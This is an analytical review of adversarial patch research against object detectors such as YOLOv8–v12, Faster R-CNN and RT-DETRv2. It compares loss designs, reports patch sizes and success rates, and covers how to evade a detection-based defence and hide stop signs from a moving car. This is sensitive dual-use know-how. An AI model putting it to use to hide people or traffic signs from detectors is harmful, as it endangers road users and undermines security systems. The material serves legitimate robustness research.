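One experiment on YOLOv8 suggests that hiding an object from a detector without objectness may take a patch almost as large as the object. To hide a child who covered 33,617 pixels, Feng and colleagues needed 27,198 pixels of patch, or 81% of the child's area. However, they counted the child as hidden only when the detector's confidence fell below 0.05, a far stricter threshold than the 0.25 at which YOLOv8 reports an object.

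The lower threshold, 0.05, comes from a defence by Feng and colleagues. They observed that when a patch hides a person, the boxes around that person usually keep scores that are too low to report but well above zero. Their defence looks for unreported boxes that score above 0.05 and inserts a small picture near them, such as a zebra optimized to be easy to disrupt. If YOLOv8 then fails to detect the zebra, the defence reports an attack. If no box scores above 0.05, the defence inserts nothing and treats the image as harmless.

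An attacker could therefore escape by pushing all the boxes on the person below 0.05. To see what this would take, Feng and colleagues optimized patches for 40 randomly chosen samples, minimizing the highest class score. Whenever the optimization ended without reaching 0.05, they enlarged the patch by 10% and started again. The average results were:

| Goal | Patch size | Patch area ÷ object area |
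|---|---|---|
| Hide the object from YOLOv8 | 11,275 pixels | 0.218 |
| Also bring the score below 0.05 | 53,913 pixels | 1.050 |

A patch about a fifth of the object's area was enough to hide the object from YOLOv8 without the defence. Getting past the defence took almost five times as many pixels, which made the average patch slightly larger than the object. At that size, the patch may work partly by covering the object.

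The sigmoid accounts for some of the extra effort. To hide an object with a score of 0.9 (a logit of 2.2), the attacker has to lower the score to 0.25 (−1.1), a logit shift of 3.3. To evade the defence, the attacker has to lower it to 0.05 (−2.9), a shift of 5.1, which is about 1.6 times as large. The patch grew by a much larger factor. One possible reason is that the visible parts of the body still supply enough evidence to keep the score above 0.05. The experiment cannot test this, and a better optimization method might have succeeded with smaller patches.

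### Patches on YOLOv9 to YOLOv12

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* reports January 2026 results on YOLOv10b, a medium-sized version of YOLOv10. This model has two output heads, one of which is normally used only in training, and the loss lowers the person logits of both. The researchers first optimized a patch on the standard detector, then alternated between retraining the detector to resist the patch and optimizing a new patch on the retrained detector. They call the first patch first-order, the next one second-order, and so on.

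The standard YOLOv10b had an AP of 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with plain grey ones. In the simplest version of the experiment, which retrained the detector only on the latest patch, optimized patches lowered AP by up to 0.16 more than grey ones did, to about 0.36. The average extra drop across all patches and detectors in that version was 0.10.

These drops look modest partly because the researchers gave each person only a 50% chance of carrying a patch. Even if a patch hid everyone who carried it and affected no one else, AP would fall only to about half its clean value, or roughly 0.3. An AP of 0.36 is much closer to that limit than to the 0.52 with grey patches.

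They also tried the patches on 21 standard detectors from the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLOv12 families, and report the average AP only in a chart. When the retraining used only the latest patches, second-order patches had a clearly larger effect on these detectors than first-order ones. The patches therefore did not depend entirely on details of the one model that supplied the logits.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the same research institute, gives figures for these four families. Its patterns consist of 256 cells in a fixed set of colours, like splinter camouflage, and the optimization moves only the points that determine the cells. The loss lowers the highest raw class score from the two heads of YOLOv10b.

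The pattern seems to have been much more effective when it covered more of the person. When the researchers placed it as a patch on people in COCO photographs, AP fell from 0.45 with random cells to 0.39–0.42 with optimized cells, depending on the colours. When they covered the clothes of computer-generated people with it, AP fell from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29. The second test also used different images for optimization, so coverage may not explain the whole gap.

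The clothing patterns, all optimized on YOLOv10b, lowered AP across the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 models by 0.37 on average. The drop ranged from 0.18 on YOLOv9e to 0.51 on YOLOv10s. Each model's drop is measured against random cells in the same colours, so it excludes the effect of merely dressing people in camouflage. However, the test was entirely digital, and a pattern that covers all of a person's clothes is much larger than an ordinary hiding patch.

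### YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETRv2 in the driving study

Cao and colleagues tested patches on three newer detectors without optimizing any patch on them. They made the patches on eight older detectors, using their own three-part loss and, for comparison, T-SEA. The table gives mAP under attack for patches optimized on YOLOv2, with YOLOv5 as an example of a detector that still has an objectness score:

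| Loss | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLO11 | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness (T-SEA) | 63.96 | 61.81 | 54.74 | 49.91 |
| Objectness × class × IoU | 56.35 | 53.08 | 44.46 | 29.85 |

Both patches lowered mAP at least as much on the three newer detectors as on YOLOv5. So a patch trained to lower YOLOv2's objectness score can also work on a detector that has no such score, presumably because it disturbs image features that both detectors use. Removing the score did not make these detectors noticeably harder to attack, although they differ from YOLOv5 in many other ways.

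The results for the newer detectors lack a random-patch control. On the eight older detectors, random patches left mAP between 80 and 88, so covering part of the person probably explains less than half of the drop on the newer ones. The attack also often failed. With the patch from the table's second row, the usual success rate was 40% on YOLOv8, 47% on YOLO11 and 50% on RT-DETRv2.

The choice of older detector also mattered. Across all eight older detectors, the patches made with the three-part loss brought mAP to between 53 and 67 on YOLOv8, between 42 and 57 on YOLO11, and between 30 and 60 on RT-DETRv2. The low value for RT-DETRv2 in the table is therefore its worst result of the eight.

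Patches can transfer to RT-DETRv2, a transformer-based detector descended from DETR. But RT-DETRv2 scores each class with a separate sigmoid and has no "no object" class, so these results do not show whether DETR's softmax makes hiding an object easier than relabelling it.

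## What there is to attack in a two-stage detector

In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network (RPN) uses objectness only to choose which boxes go to the second-stage head, and the head's class score becomes the detection's confidence. To hide a person, a patch must either keep every good box around the person from reaching the head or stop the head from recognizing the person in the boxes that reach it.

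### How the RPN chooses its proposals

The RPN has nine preset boxes, called anchors, at each grid position. For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and four offsets that move and resize the anchor to fit a nearby object. Ren and colleagues then run NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.7 and pass a fixed number of the top-ranked boxes to the head, with no minimum score. If that number is 300, a box with an objectness of 0.05 becomes a proposal as long as fewer than 300 of the remaining boxes rank above it.

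A widely used implementation works in much the same way. At inference, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn* keeps up to 1,000 boxes before NMS and up to 1,000 after it. Its minimum objectness score defaults to 0.0, which excludes nothing. According to the comments in Debian's *File: rpn.py*, a copy of the library's RPN code, the detector drops proposals that do not exceed this minimum, so raising it to 0.5 would remove every box with an objectness score of 0.5 or lower.

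Ren and colleagues measured how much the ranking matters by replacing the top-ranked proposals with a random sample of the RPN's boxes. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Number of proposals | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1 | 44.6 |
| 300 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| 1,000 | 56.3 | 55.8 |

With 1,000 places, losing the ranking lowered the score by only half a point, because so many boxes fit each object. If 100 of the 20,000 boxes fit a person well, a random sample of 1,000 contains five of them on average and misses all of them less than 1% of the time. An attack that only scrambled the ranking would therefore achieve little, and to hide someone it has to push that person's boxes towards the bottom.

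When Ren and colleagues kept the ranking but used the unadjusted anchors as proposals, mAP fell to 51.3 with 1,000 proposals and 52.1 with 300. With 1,000 proposals, the offsets mattered more than the ranking. With 300, removing either lowered mAP by about the same amount. An attack on the RPN can therefore also do damage by moving the boxes.

### What the head does with a proposal

The head comes from *Fast R-CNN* (2015), an earlier detector that got its proposals from a separate program. Proposals differ in size, but the head needs a fixed-size input, so the detector first pools the features in each proposal. It divides the part of the feature map inside the proposal into a grid, typically 7 by 7, and reduces each cell to one value per feature. The original version takes the highest value in each cell, while newer ones average interpolated values.

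A person who fills a box of 160 by 480 pixels covers 10 by 30 feature positions, at one position per 16 pixels. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid then covers about 1.4 by 4.3 positions. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels on the chest covers the area of about three of the 49 cells. It affects more cells than that, because each feature depends on a wide area of the image, but the detection head still receives information from the person's head and legs.

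The head uses the pooled features to compute a softmax over the object classes and background, along with a refined box for each class. As in SSD, the person probability can fall because the background probability rises, without the detector assigning a false label. By default, PyTorch keeps a class if its probability exceeds 0.05, runs NMS again and returns at most 100 detections per image. Applications usually set a higher probability threshold.

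The second stage also learns to classify badly placed proposals as background. In PyTorch's default settings, a proposal counts as an object during training only if its IoU with an annotated object is at least 0.5. A proposal that is the same size as a person's true box but shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, and any larger shift makes it a training example for background. An attack that moves all the proposals far enough can therefore hide a person even if the proposals' objectness stays high.

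### A fall in objectness from 0.95 to 0.30

Suppose 2,000 boxes remain after the RPN's NMS and the head takes the top 1,000 by objectness. Eight boxes fit a person well and have an objectness of 0.95, the highest in the image. Another 100 boxes, on other objects and confusing background, score between 0.30 and 0.95. The rest score below 0.30, and the 1,000th box scores 0.02.

A patch now lowers the eight boxes to just under 0.30. They drop to places 101 to 108 and still reach the head. If the class scores do not change, the result differs completely from YOLOv2, where objectness is part of the confidence:

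| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Person probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in YOLOv2 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Confidence in Faster R-CNN | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 misses the person but Faster R-CNN does not. To keep the boxes from reaching the second-stage head, the patch would have to lower the scores of all eight below 0.02, since one surviving box can be enough for a detection. This would take a logit shift of about 6.8, compared with 3.8 to reach 0.30.

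The outcome depends on how many proposals the detector keeps. If it kept 300, the eight boxes would still get through, but if it kept 100, they would all be discarded and the person would go undetected. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, using 100 proposals instead of 300 lowered mAP on clean images by less than two points. A designer might accept that loss for speed, which would make the ranking easier to attack.

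A patch also has limited influence on the score a box needs to qualify. In the version of Faster R-CNN built on VGG-16, the RPN's scores at each position depend on a window of 228 by 228 pixels, and deeper networks have larger windows. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels overlaps the windows of about 18 by 18 positions, or roughly 3,000 of the 20,000 anchors. It cannot change the scores of the other anchors, so it leaves most of the background boxes that compete with the person unaffected. An attacker can also push the person down the ranking by raising the scores of many competing boxes. DPatch, a 2018 attack whose patch need not touch the object, draws proposals to the patch itself.

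The example assumes that the patch changes objectness and leaves the class scores alone. In practice the two stages share most of their layers, so a pattern that disturbs the RPN will often disturb the head too. An attack on objectness can then succeed by disturbing the head, which has little to do with the ranking. But a loss on objectness doesn't directly push the class scores down, which may be why minimizing class probability worked better on Faster R-CNN in the store study.

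### Four attacks and their targets

Researchers have attacked each stage separately and both together. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the RPN. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) attacks the head's class scores with a method called Dense Adversary Generation, and *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacks the same scores with printed stop signs. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) attacks both the RPN and the class scores with a method called UPC.

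| Attack | What it changes | What the loss targets |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Every pixel of the image, slightly | RPN objectness and offsets |
| Dense Adversary Generation | Every pixel of the image, slightly | Class scores in the head |
| ShapeShifter | The red surface of a stop sign | Class scores in the head |
| UPC | Patterns on clothing and accessories | RPN objectness and boxes, class scores and final boxes |

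Only UPC closely resembles a hiding patch. ShapeShifter repaints most of the object, and the other two add faint noise computed separately for each image. This noise can change the scores of all anchors, including distant background boxes, so its success does not show that a patch could do the same.

### Li and colleagues: objectness and offsets

The loss of Li and colleagues includes only proposals with an objectness above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a real object. For these it adds two terms:

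- **Label loss.** The sum of log(s), where s is the objectness. Lowering it lowers the scores.
- **Shape loss.** The sum of the squared differences between the four predicted offsets and a false target, which is 100,000 for each offset. Lowering it drives the boxes away from their objects and distorts their size.

The experiment used 3,000 COCO photographs and faint noise, with a typical change of no more than about 8 brightness levels out of 255. On the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 59.2 to 5.1. On four versions with other feature networks, it fell from between 47.1 and 64.8 to between 10.5 and 17.3. Random noise changed mAP by less than a point.

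These figures show that an attack aimed only at the first stage can ruin the final output, but Li and colleagues did not test the two loss terms separately, so we cannot tell whether lowering objectness was the cause. The formula suggests that the shape loss caused most of the damage. With a target of 100,000, its gradient on each offset is about 200,000, whereas the gradient of the label loss on an objectness logit is at most 0.6. Li and colleagues add the two gradients and rescale the sum to a fixed length, so the shape loss determines almost the entire direction of each step unless their code weights the terms differently.

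How the optimization ended supports the same conclusion. It stops early once no proposal meets the two conditions, but Li and colleagues report that every run reached the limit of 210 steps. Some proposals on the objects therefore kept an objectness above 0.4 throughout, yet the detector still mostly failed.

mAP can be low even when the detector still finds the objects. Li and colleagues show one image in which the detector misses a person and another in which it names the object correctly but draws a distorted box. Both count as misses at an IoU of 0.5. Wu and colleagues also targeted the RPN with patches, using a loss that lowered its objectness scores and had no term for the boxes.

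### Dense Adversary Generation: a wrong class for every proposal

Xie and colleagues leave the ranking alone and try to make the head misclassify the proposals. They assign each proposal on an object a wrong class at random and minimize

sum over proposals of (score of the true class − score of the wrong class)

The attack uses logits as scores, which avoids the weak gradient of a probability close to 1. After each step, it drops the proposals that the head already misclassifies and continues with the rest. It stops when none are left or after 150 steps.

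Xie and colleagues' attack lowered the mAP of the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 69.14 to 5.92, and needed about 41 steps on average. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the finished noise, mAP was 68.68, so the effect came from the noise's pattern, not its amount.

The attack is designed mainly to relabel objects. Background is only one of the 20 wrong classes the method can choose as a target, so most objects are assigned another object class. The fall in mAP shows that the head's class scores are easy to change with noise over the whole image, but it doesn't show how often objects disappeared.

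### Why the attacked proposals change

A loss on the head's scores is computed over a particular set of proposals, and the proposals depend on the image. Suppose the RPN passes on six boxes around a person, and an attack changes the pixels until the head classifies all six as background. The new pixels also change the RPN's scores and offsets. When the detector processes the altered image, the RPN may pass on a box that ranked too low before, and another box may lie 15 pixels further left. If the head gives either of them a person probability of 0.8, the detector reports the person, even though the attack succeeded on all six boxes in its loss.

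Xie and colleagues ran into this problem when they used only the RPN's normal output of around 300 proposals. They therefore raised the IoU limit for the RPN's NMS from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the noise, which left about 3,000 proposals. If two boxes of the same size, each 100 pixels wide, are offset only horizontally, NMS at 0.7 deletes the lower-scoring one when the offset is less than about 18 pixels. At 0.9, the offset has to be less than about 5 pixels. With proposals this closely spaced, any new one is likely to lie very near one that the attack has already defeated, so the head will probably misclassify it too. Their chart shows that the attack grew stronger as they included more proposals.

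Chen and colleagues update the proposals instead. At every step they run the RPN on the current version of the stop sign, treat the resulting boxes as fixed and compute the gradient of the head's loss for those boxes. The loss is therefore always based on current proposals, but the gradient doesn't account for how changing the sign will change the next set.

Holding the boxes fixed also limits the gradient information available to the optimizer. Ranking and NMS either keep a box or delete it, so they provide no useful gradient, and the gradient of the head's loss does not pass through the RPN's objectness scores. The head's loss can therefore lower the ranks of a person's boxes only by accident, through the features the two stages share. One of Ren and colleagues' methods for training the detector uses a similar shortcut, ignoring how the loss depends on the proposals' coordinates.

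This is less of a problem with YOLOv2 because its 845 boxes belong to fixed grid cells. The boxes can move and their scores can change, but no new box can appear outside a loss that covers all 845.

### ShapeShifter: a class loss that often hid the sign

Chen and colleagues tried to make Faster R-CNN classify a stop sign as something else. For each proposal, they computed a classification loss that is low when the head assigns the target class, then averaged it over all proposals and over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. A second term penalized changes to the original sign, and the attack could alter only the red area, so the white letters stayed legible.

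They made three stop signs, one meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball and one as any wrong class. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and ignored detections with a confidence below 0.3. The detector's top label for the first sign was "person" in 87% of the photographs. For the second, it was "sports ball" in only 40%, but the detector failed to label the sign as a stop sign in 93%. The most common wrong label for the third sign was "clock".

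From a moving car, the same signs frequently produced no detection at all:

| Intended class | Video frames | Stop sign | Other label | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong class | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Three adversarial signs went undetected in 53%, 64% and 98% of frames, although the detector recognized an ordinary stop sign beside each of them in every frame. An attack on class scores alone can therefore hide an object from a two-stage detector, even when its loss is designed to produce a false label. Indoors, however, each sign went undetected in at most one of 15 photographs.

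Distance may explain the difference. The car started about 200 feet away, while the furthest indoor photograph was taken from 40 feet. Chen and colleagues noticed that the detector could not recognize some classes, such as trucks, when they were very small. From far away, a pattern might therefore suppress "stop sign" without showing enough detail for the intended class, so that no object class reaches 0.3. Lighting and motion also differed. They did not record the RPN's scores, so some of the signs may have disappeared because no good proposal reached the head.

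### UPC: both stages at once

Huang and colleagues optimized universal patterns for up to eight regions of a person's clothing and accessories. The loss has three main parts:

- **RPN loss.** For each proposal, this adds the distance between its objectness and the target score for background to the objectness times the distance between its box and a preset false box. The second part falls if the box moves to the false position or if its objectness drops.
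- **Class loss.** This lowers the probability of "person" in the top-ranked proposals and raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, "dog" or "bird" in the main tests.
- **Box loss.** This pushes the head's refined boxes towards false positions.

A smaller term keeps the patterns smooth. The optimization uses only the RPN loss for the first 100 steps, to reduce the number of good proposals, and then adds the other two losses. Like Xie and colleagues, Huang and colleagues use a dense set of proposals for the class loss, because otherwise a new set of proposals could restore the detection.

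They tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes and compared the full loss with the class loss alone. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still recognized the person with a confidence of at least 0.5:

| Pose | VGG-16, class loss | VGG-16, full loss | ResNet-101, class loss | ResNet-101, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 18% | 7% | 30% | 11% |
| Walking | 6% | 4% | 16% | 6% |
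| Sitting | 54% | 46% | 65% | 56% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-101 extract the image features. Without patterns, the detectors recognized the person in 95% to 99% of the images.

The full loss was stronger than the class loss alone in all six comparisons, by 2 to 19 percentage points, but the class loss produced most of the effect. For standing people and VGG-16, the class loss alone lowered recognition by 80 points, and the additional terms lowered it by another 11.

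This is the closest any of the four attacks comes to an ablation by stage, but it does not settle the role of the RPN. The full loss adds both the RPN loss and the box loss on the head, so either could account for the gain. Huang and colleagues do not report a test with the RPN loss alone, although their optimization begins with it. A useful comparison would separate the effects of lower objectness, displaced proposals and displaced final boxes.

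Other choices had a larger effect than the extra losses. Besides lighting and viewpoint, Huang and colleagues simulated the stretching and bending of the patterns during optimization. With the full loss, the VGG-16 detector still recognized 66% of standing people when they left out the stretching and bending, but only 7% when they included it. Coverage also mattered. The detector recognized 39% of people with three patterns, 37% with seven and 7% with eight.

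The measure counts a person labelled as a dog as a success, so it doesn't show how many people disappeared. In videos of real volunteers wearing the patterns, the detector recognized a person in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. Huang and colleagues' sample frames show boxes labelled "dog" around the people.

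## Attacking the strongest box or all boxes

A detector scores many boxes around one person, but the optimizer that adjusts a patch works by lowering a single number. The aggregation rule turns the scores into that number and determines which boxes produce a gradient, and therefore which boxes the next change to the patch will suppress.

### The rules in use

In the formulas below, s is the score of a box, whichever score the patch targets, and i numbers the boxes. The simplest rule takes the highest score and ignores the rest:

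L = max over i of s(i)

Thys and colleagues take the maximum of the objectness scores in an image. In *AdvART*, Guesmi and colleagues take the maximum of objectness times person probability and average it over the training images. In the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu and colleagues (2020) count only boxes that overlap the person by more than a set amount, and raise any score below a floor to that floor. Once all those boxes score below the floor, the loss stops changing and its gradient is zero.

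A mean uses every box in a chosen set:

L = (1/n) × sum over i of s(i)

The stated goal of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* is to lower the mean confidence of all boxes labelled "person", but its loss averages the confidences of only the boxes above a confidence threshold, because those are the most likely to survive filtering. In *RPATTACK*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) average the squared confidences, which gives high-confidence boxes more weight.

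A hinge is zero up to a cut-off and rises beyond it. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, sum it over all boxes i and all object classes c:

L = sum over i and c of max(0, s(i, c) − t)

The cut-off t is the score at which the detector reports an object. The sum includes every class except background, so a box still adds to the loss if the patch only changes its label. If a patch lowers a box's person score to 0.2 but raises its dog score to 0.7, the loss with t = 0.5 is still 0.2.

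In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues square the hinge and apply it to the raw score z, which is positive when the detector considers an object present:

L = sum over i of max(0, z(i) + 1)²

Every box with a raw score above −1 adds to this loss. If a sigmoid converts the raw scores, −1 corresponds to 0.27. Wu and colleagues chose this cut-off to avoid wasting the patch's "capacity" on boxes that already score far below the detection threshold.

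### Five boxes on one person

Suppose five boxes on a person score 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, each score is the output of one sigmoid, and the detection threshold is 0.5. The table shows each box's share of the total gradient with respect to the logits, as a rounded percentage.

| Rule | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all five | 10 | 12 | 17 | 32 | 28 |
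| Mean of squares | 15 | 17 | 23 | 31 | 14 |
| Mean above 0.5 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 45 | 0 |
| Hinge at 0.5 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 45 | 0 |
| Squared hinge on logits | 31 | 29 | 25 | 13 | 1 |

The box at 0.30 is already harmless, yet it receives 28% of the plain mean's gradient, while the strongest box, which the detector would report, receives only 10%. A sigmoid is almost flat near 1, so a loss built from probabilities has its largest gradients on boxes of moderate confidence.

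Excluding boxes that score below 0.5 removes the wasted pull on the weakest box but leaves the pull on the others uneven. The squared hinge reverses the order and pulls hardest on the highest-scoring boxes, because its pull is proportional to how far the raw score lies above −1. Part of this change comes from using raw scores, since an unsquared hinge on the same scores would pull equally on all five boxes.

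Suppose the optimizer lowers the top box's confidence from 0.92 to 0.40 and the other four don't change. The detector still reports the person, with a confidence of 0.90.

| Rule | Loss before | Loss after | Boxes that now get a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all five | 0.71 | 0.61 | all five |
| Mean of squares | 0.57 | 0.43 | all five |
| Mean above 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 |
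| Hinge at 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 |
| Squared hinge on logits | 31.5 | 20.1 | all five |

The maximum hardly changes, which accurately reflects how visible the person is. The hinge falls by a third because one of the four boxes that must be suppressed is gone. Under the squared hinge, the box at 0.40 still gets about 7% of the gradient because it is above the 0.27 cut-off.

### Speed against accuracy

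The maximum exactly matches the condition for hiding, because if the highest score on a person is below the threshold, so are all the others. But it works on one box at a time. If every update lowered the logit of the top box by 0.1 and left the other boxes alone, bringing all five below 0.5 would take about 70 updates. A rule that lowered the four strong boxes together, by 0.1 each per update, would need 25.

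Real boxes are not independent. If a change to the patch disrupts features that all five boxes share, attacking only the strongest box at each step can also suppress all five in about 25 updates. The number of updates needed to attack one box at a time therefore depends on how much the boxes' features overlap.

A plain mean has the opposite problem, because it can fall a long way while one box keeps a high score. If patch A leaves one box at 0.92 and lowers the other four to 0.05 each, while patch B leaves all five at 0.45, patch A has the lower mean but only patch B hides the person.

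| Rule | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Mean of all five | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Mean of squares | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Mean above 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 (no boxes left) |
| Hinge at 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Squared hinge on logits | 11.9 | 3.2 |

Both the plain mean and the mean of squares are lower for patch A, the one that fails. Including background boxes makes the mean an even worse guide. If YOLOv2's other 840 boxes score 0.01 each, lowering them all to 0.005 reduces the plain mean more than erasing the person would. A patch cannot affect most of those boxes, but the example shows why a mean needs a threshold or some other way of choosing its boxes.

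The threshold can make the loss rise even when the patch has improved. If the box at 0.60 drops to 0.49, it leaves the set, and the mean score rises from 0.82 to 0.89. The optimizer can still follow the gradient, which it computes for the boxes currently in the set. But a researcher who picks the patch with the lowest loss may choose a worse one, and a program that lowers the learning rate when the loss stops falling may do so too early.

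Guesmi and colleagues say they use only the top box to make each iteration faster, and Cao and colleagues say that averaging, as an earlier attack did, takes much more computation than optimizing the maximum. For a single image, using only the maximum probably saves little computation, because the detector has to compute all the scores anyway and backpropagation obtains the gradient of their sum in one pass. Averaging over many transformed copies of an image takes a lot of computation, but that is a separate choice from how to combine boxes. The loss of Cao and colleagues uses ten boxes, a compromise between one box and all.

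### Why a hinge needs a margin

A hinge loss with a cut-off of exactly 0.5 stops lowering a box's score once it reaches 0.49. A small change in lighting or angle could then raise the score to 0.52 and bring the detection back. Wu and colleagues guard against this by pushing scores down to 0.27, which is one unit below the 0.5 cut-off in logits.

The hinge loss in *DPAttack* has no such margin, but the attack has little need for one. Wu, Dai and Xia compute a separate digital pattern for each image, count the boxes still scoring above the cut-off after each step, and stop when none remain. Each pattern only has to work on the image it was computed for, whereas a universal patch has to work on new people and scenes, where the scores will vary.

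The width of the margin is a matter of judgement. A wide margin brings back the problem of spending effort on harmless boxes, while a narrow one leaves many boxes just below the threshold. A loss on the maximum score with no floor keeps lowering the top box's score even after the person has disappeared. That would be useful against the defence by Feng and colleagues, which looks for unreported boxes scoring above 0.05. A patch that brought every box to 0.25 would reduce the hinge loss of Wu and colleagues to zero, but the defence could still find those boxes.

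### Averaging over images and several people

The maximum selects one box per image, but a universal patch trains on many images. Thys and colleagues also vary the patch at random, so the strongest box on the same person can change from one view to the next. Averaged over all these views, the gradient of the maximum is

sum over i of (chance that box i is strongest) × (average gradient of box i when it is)

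Suppose the five boxes from the example are the strongest in 50%, 30%, 18%, 2% and 0% of views. The first four all influence the patch, but the fifth does not, because it never causes a detection. Averaging the maximum over views is therefore close to taking a weighted sum, with the weight on boxes that would otherwise be reported. Each image still gives the patch only one box's gradient, so individual updates are noisy, but a batch of eight images can supply gradients from up to eight different boxes.

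This doesn't help with an image that contains several people. If the strongest box on one person scores 0.92 and the strongest on another scores 0.80, the second person contributes nothing to the loss until the first score drops below 0.80. That may never happen, for example because the patch is badly placed on the first person. Thys and colleagues found that most of their failures involved a patch away from the centre of the body. If the first score stays above 0.80, the optimizer gets no signal from the second person in that image.

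When the loss is the maximum objectness in the image, an object without a patch can also determine it. If a bus has the highest score, at 0.95, the loss stays at 0.95 even when the patch lowers a person's score. Thys and colleagues define their loss as this maximum, though they also describe measuring the scores of the people still detected. The difference probably mattered little for their training photographs, which show mostly pedestrians. It could matter a great deal in street scenes, and the overlap condition that Xu and colleagues use avoids the problem.

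Another solution is to take the maximum for each person separately and add the results, so that everyone contributes a gradient. Sums over all boxes include everyone automatically. They also give more weight to crowded images. A photograph of ten people affects the patch about ten times as much as a photograph of one, unless the loss divides by the number of people or boxes.

### A direct test of the rule

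Few studies change the aggregation rule and leave everything else alone. One that does is Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*. Their attack computes small patches for each image and optimizes their shape and position as well as their pixels. They compared three losses on the class score:

- the score of the strongest box only
- the sum over all boxes that the detector could report as the target, with equal weights
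- the same sum with each box weighted by its IoU with the target, so that well-placed boxes count for more

They ran the test on photographs of people from COCO and frames of cars from driving videos. An attack succeeded if no box with the correct label overlapped the target at all, so relabelling counted as success. The first figure in each cell is the average patch area needed, as a percentage of the object's area, and lower is better for the attacker. The figure in brackets is the percentage of attacks that succeeded under a fixed limit on patch area.

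| Target and detector | Strongest box | All boxes equally | Weighted by IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Mask R-CNN | 20.0 (9.6) | 14.5 (30.8) | 9.7 (60.9) |
| People, YOLOv3 | 13.0 (15.4) | 6.6 (60.2) | 5.6 (63.8) |
| Cars, Mask R-CNN | 17.4 (11.0) | 4.9 (59.7) | 4.7 (62.2) |
| Cars, YOLOv3 | 3.3 (57.1) | 3.0 (62.1) | 2.8 (63.5) |

The rules rank in the same order in all four rows, but the gaps vary widely. For cars, attacking only the strongest box required 3.5 times as much area as attacking all boxes equally on Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector built on Faster R-CNN, but only 1.1 times as much on YOLOv3. The success rates exaggerate some differences because the area limits are close to what the weighted version needs. For people on Mask R-CNN, the limit was 10% of the object's area and the weighted version needed 9.7% on average, so a method that needed slightly larger patches would fail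 on many of the same images.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result for the maximum to the top box changing repeatedly during optimization. Each change pulls the patch towards a different place, which makes the search for a position unstable. They attribute the smaller disadvantage of equal weights to the many inaccurate boxes in the sum, which pull the patch towards slightly worse positions.

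Both explanations concern moving patches, whereas most hiding patches have a fixed place on the body. Another part of the same study suggests that the disadvantage of the maximum may disappear when the position is fixed. It includes a version of the weighted attack with a patch fixed in the centre of the object, and an adaptation of the attack by Thys and colleagues with a patch in the same place. The adaptation lowers class scores on these two detectors and presumably keeps the maximum. The table gives the average area needed, again as a percentage of the object's area:

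| Target and detector | Maximum, fixed patch | Weighted by IoU, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| People, Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 17.7 |
| People, SSD | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Cars, Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| Cars, SSD | 6.2 | 7.5 |

Using the maximum required less patch area in three of the four cases. The comparison is confounded because the weighted version also had to keep its texture close to the original image, which probably made its patches larger. The detectors also differ from those in the first test. Still, the large advantage of using many boxes does not appear here, which fits the explanation that using the maximum mainly disrupts the search for a position.

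Neither test used universal patches or random transformations, so neither included the averaging that softens the maximum. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would compare for a printed patch trained on thousands of photographs.

### What other comparisons leave open

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the attack of Thys and colleagues. Their pseudocode averages the confidences for each batch of images, but does not show whether it averages over all boxes or only the top box of each image. They attribute their new baseline's improvement to a different learning-rate schedule and a smaller patch during training. For patches optimized on YOLOv2, those changes lowered the average mAP on seven other detectors from 36.46 to 16.59. The later ablations vary the image augmentation, random changes to the detector and random erasure of parts of the patch, but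 not how the confidences are aggregated.

Because that improvement is so large, it is risky to infer the best rule by comparing complete attacks. If changing the schedule and patch size can halve mAP, an attack that uses the mean may beat one that uses the maximum for reasons unrelated to either rule. The 2026 study of pedestrian detectors does not answer the question either, because it removes whole terms from its loss and never replaces the mean with a maximum. Cao and colleagues vary the scores in their product, but their published comparison of losses does not isolate the effect of the number of boxes.

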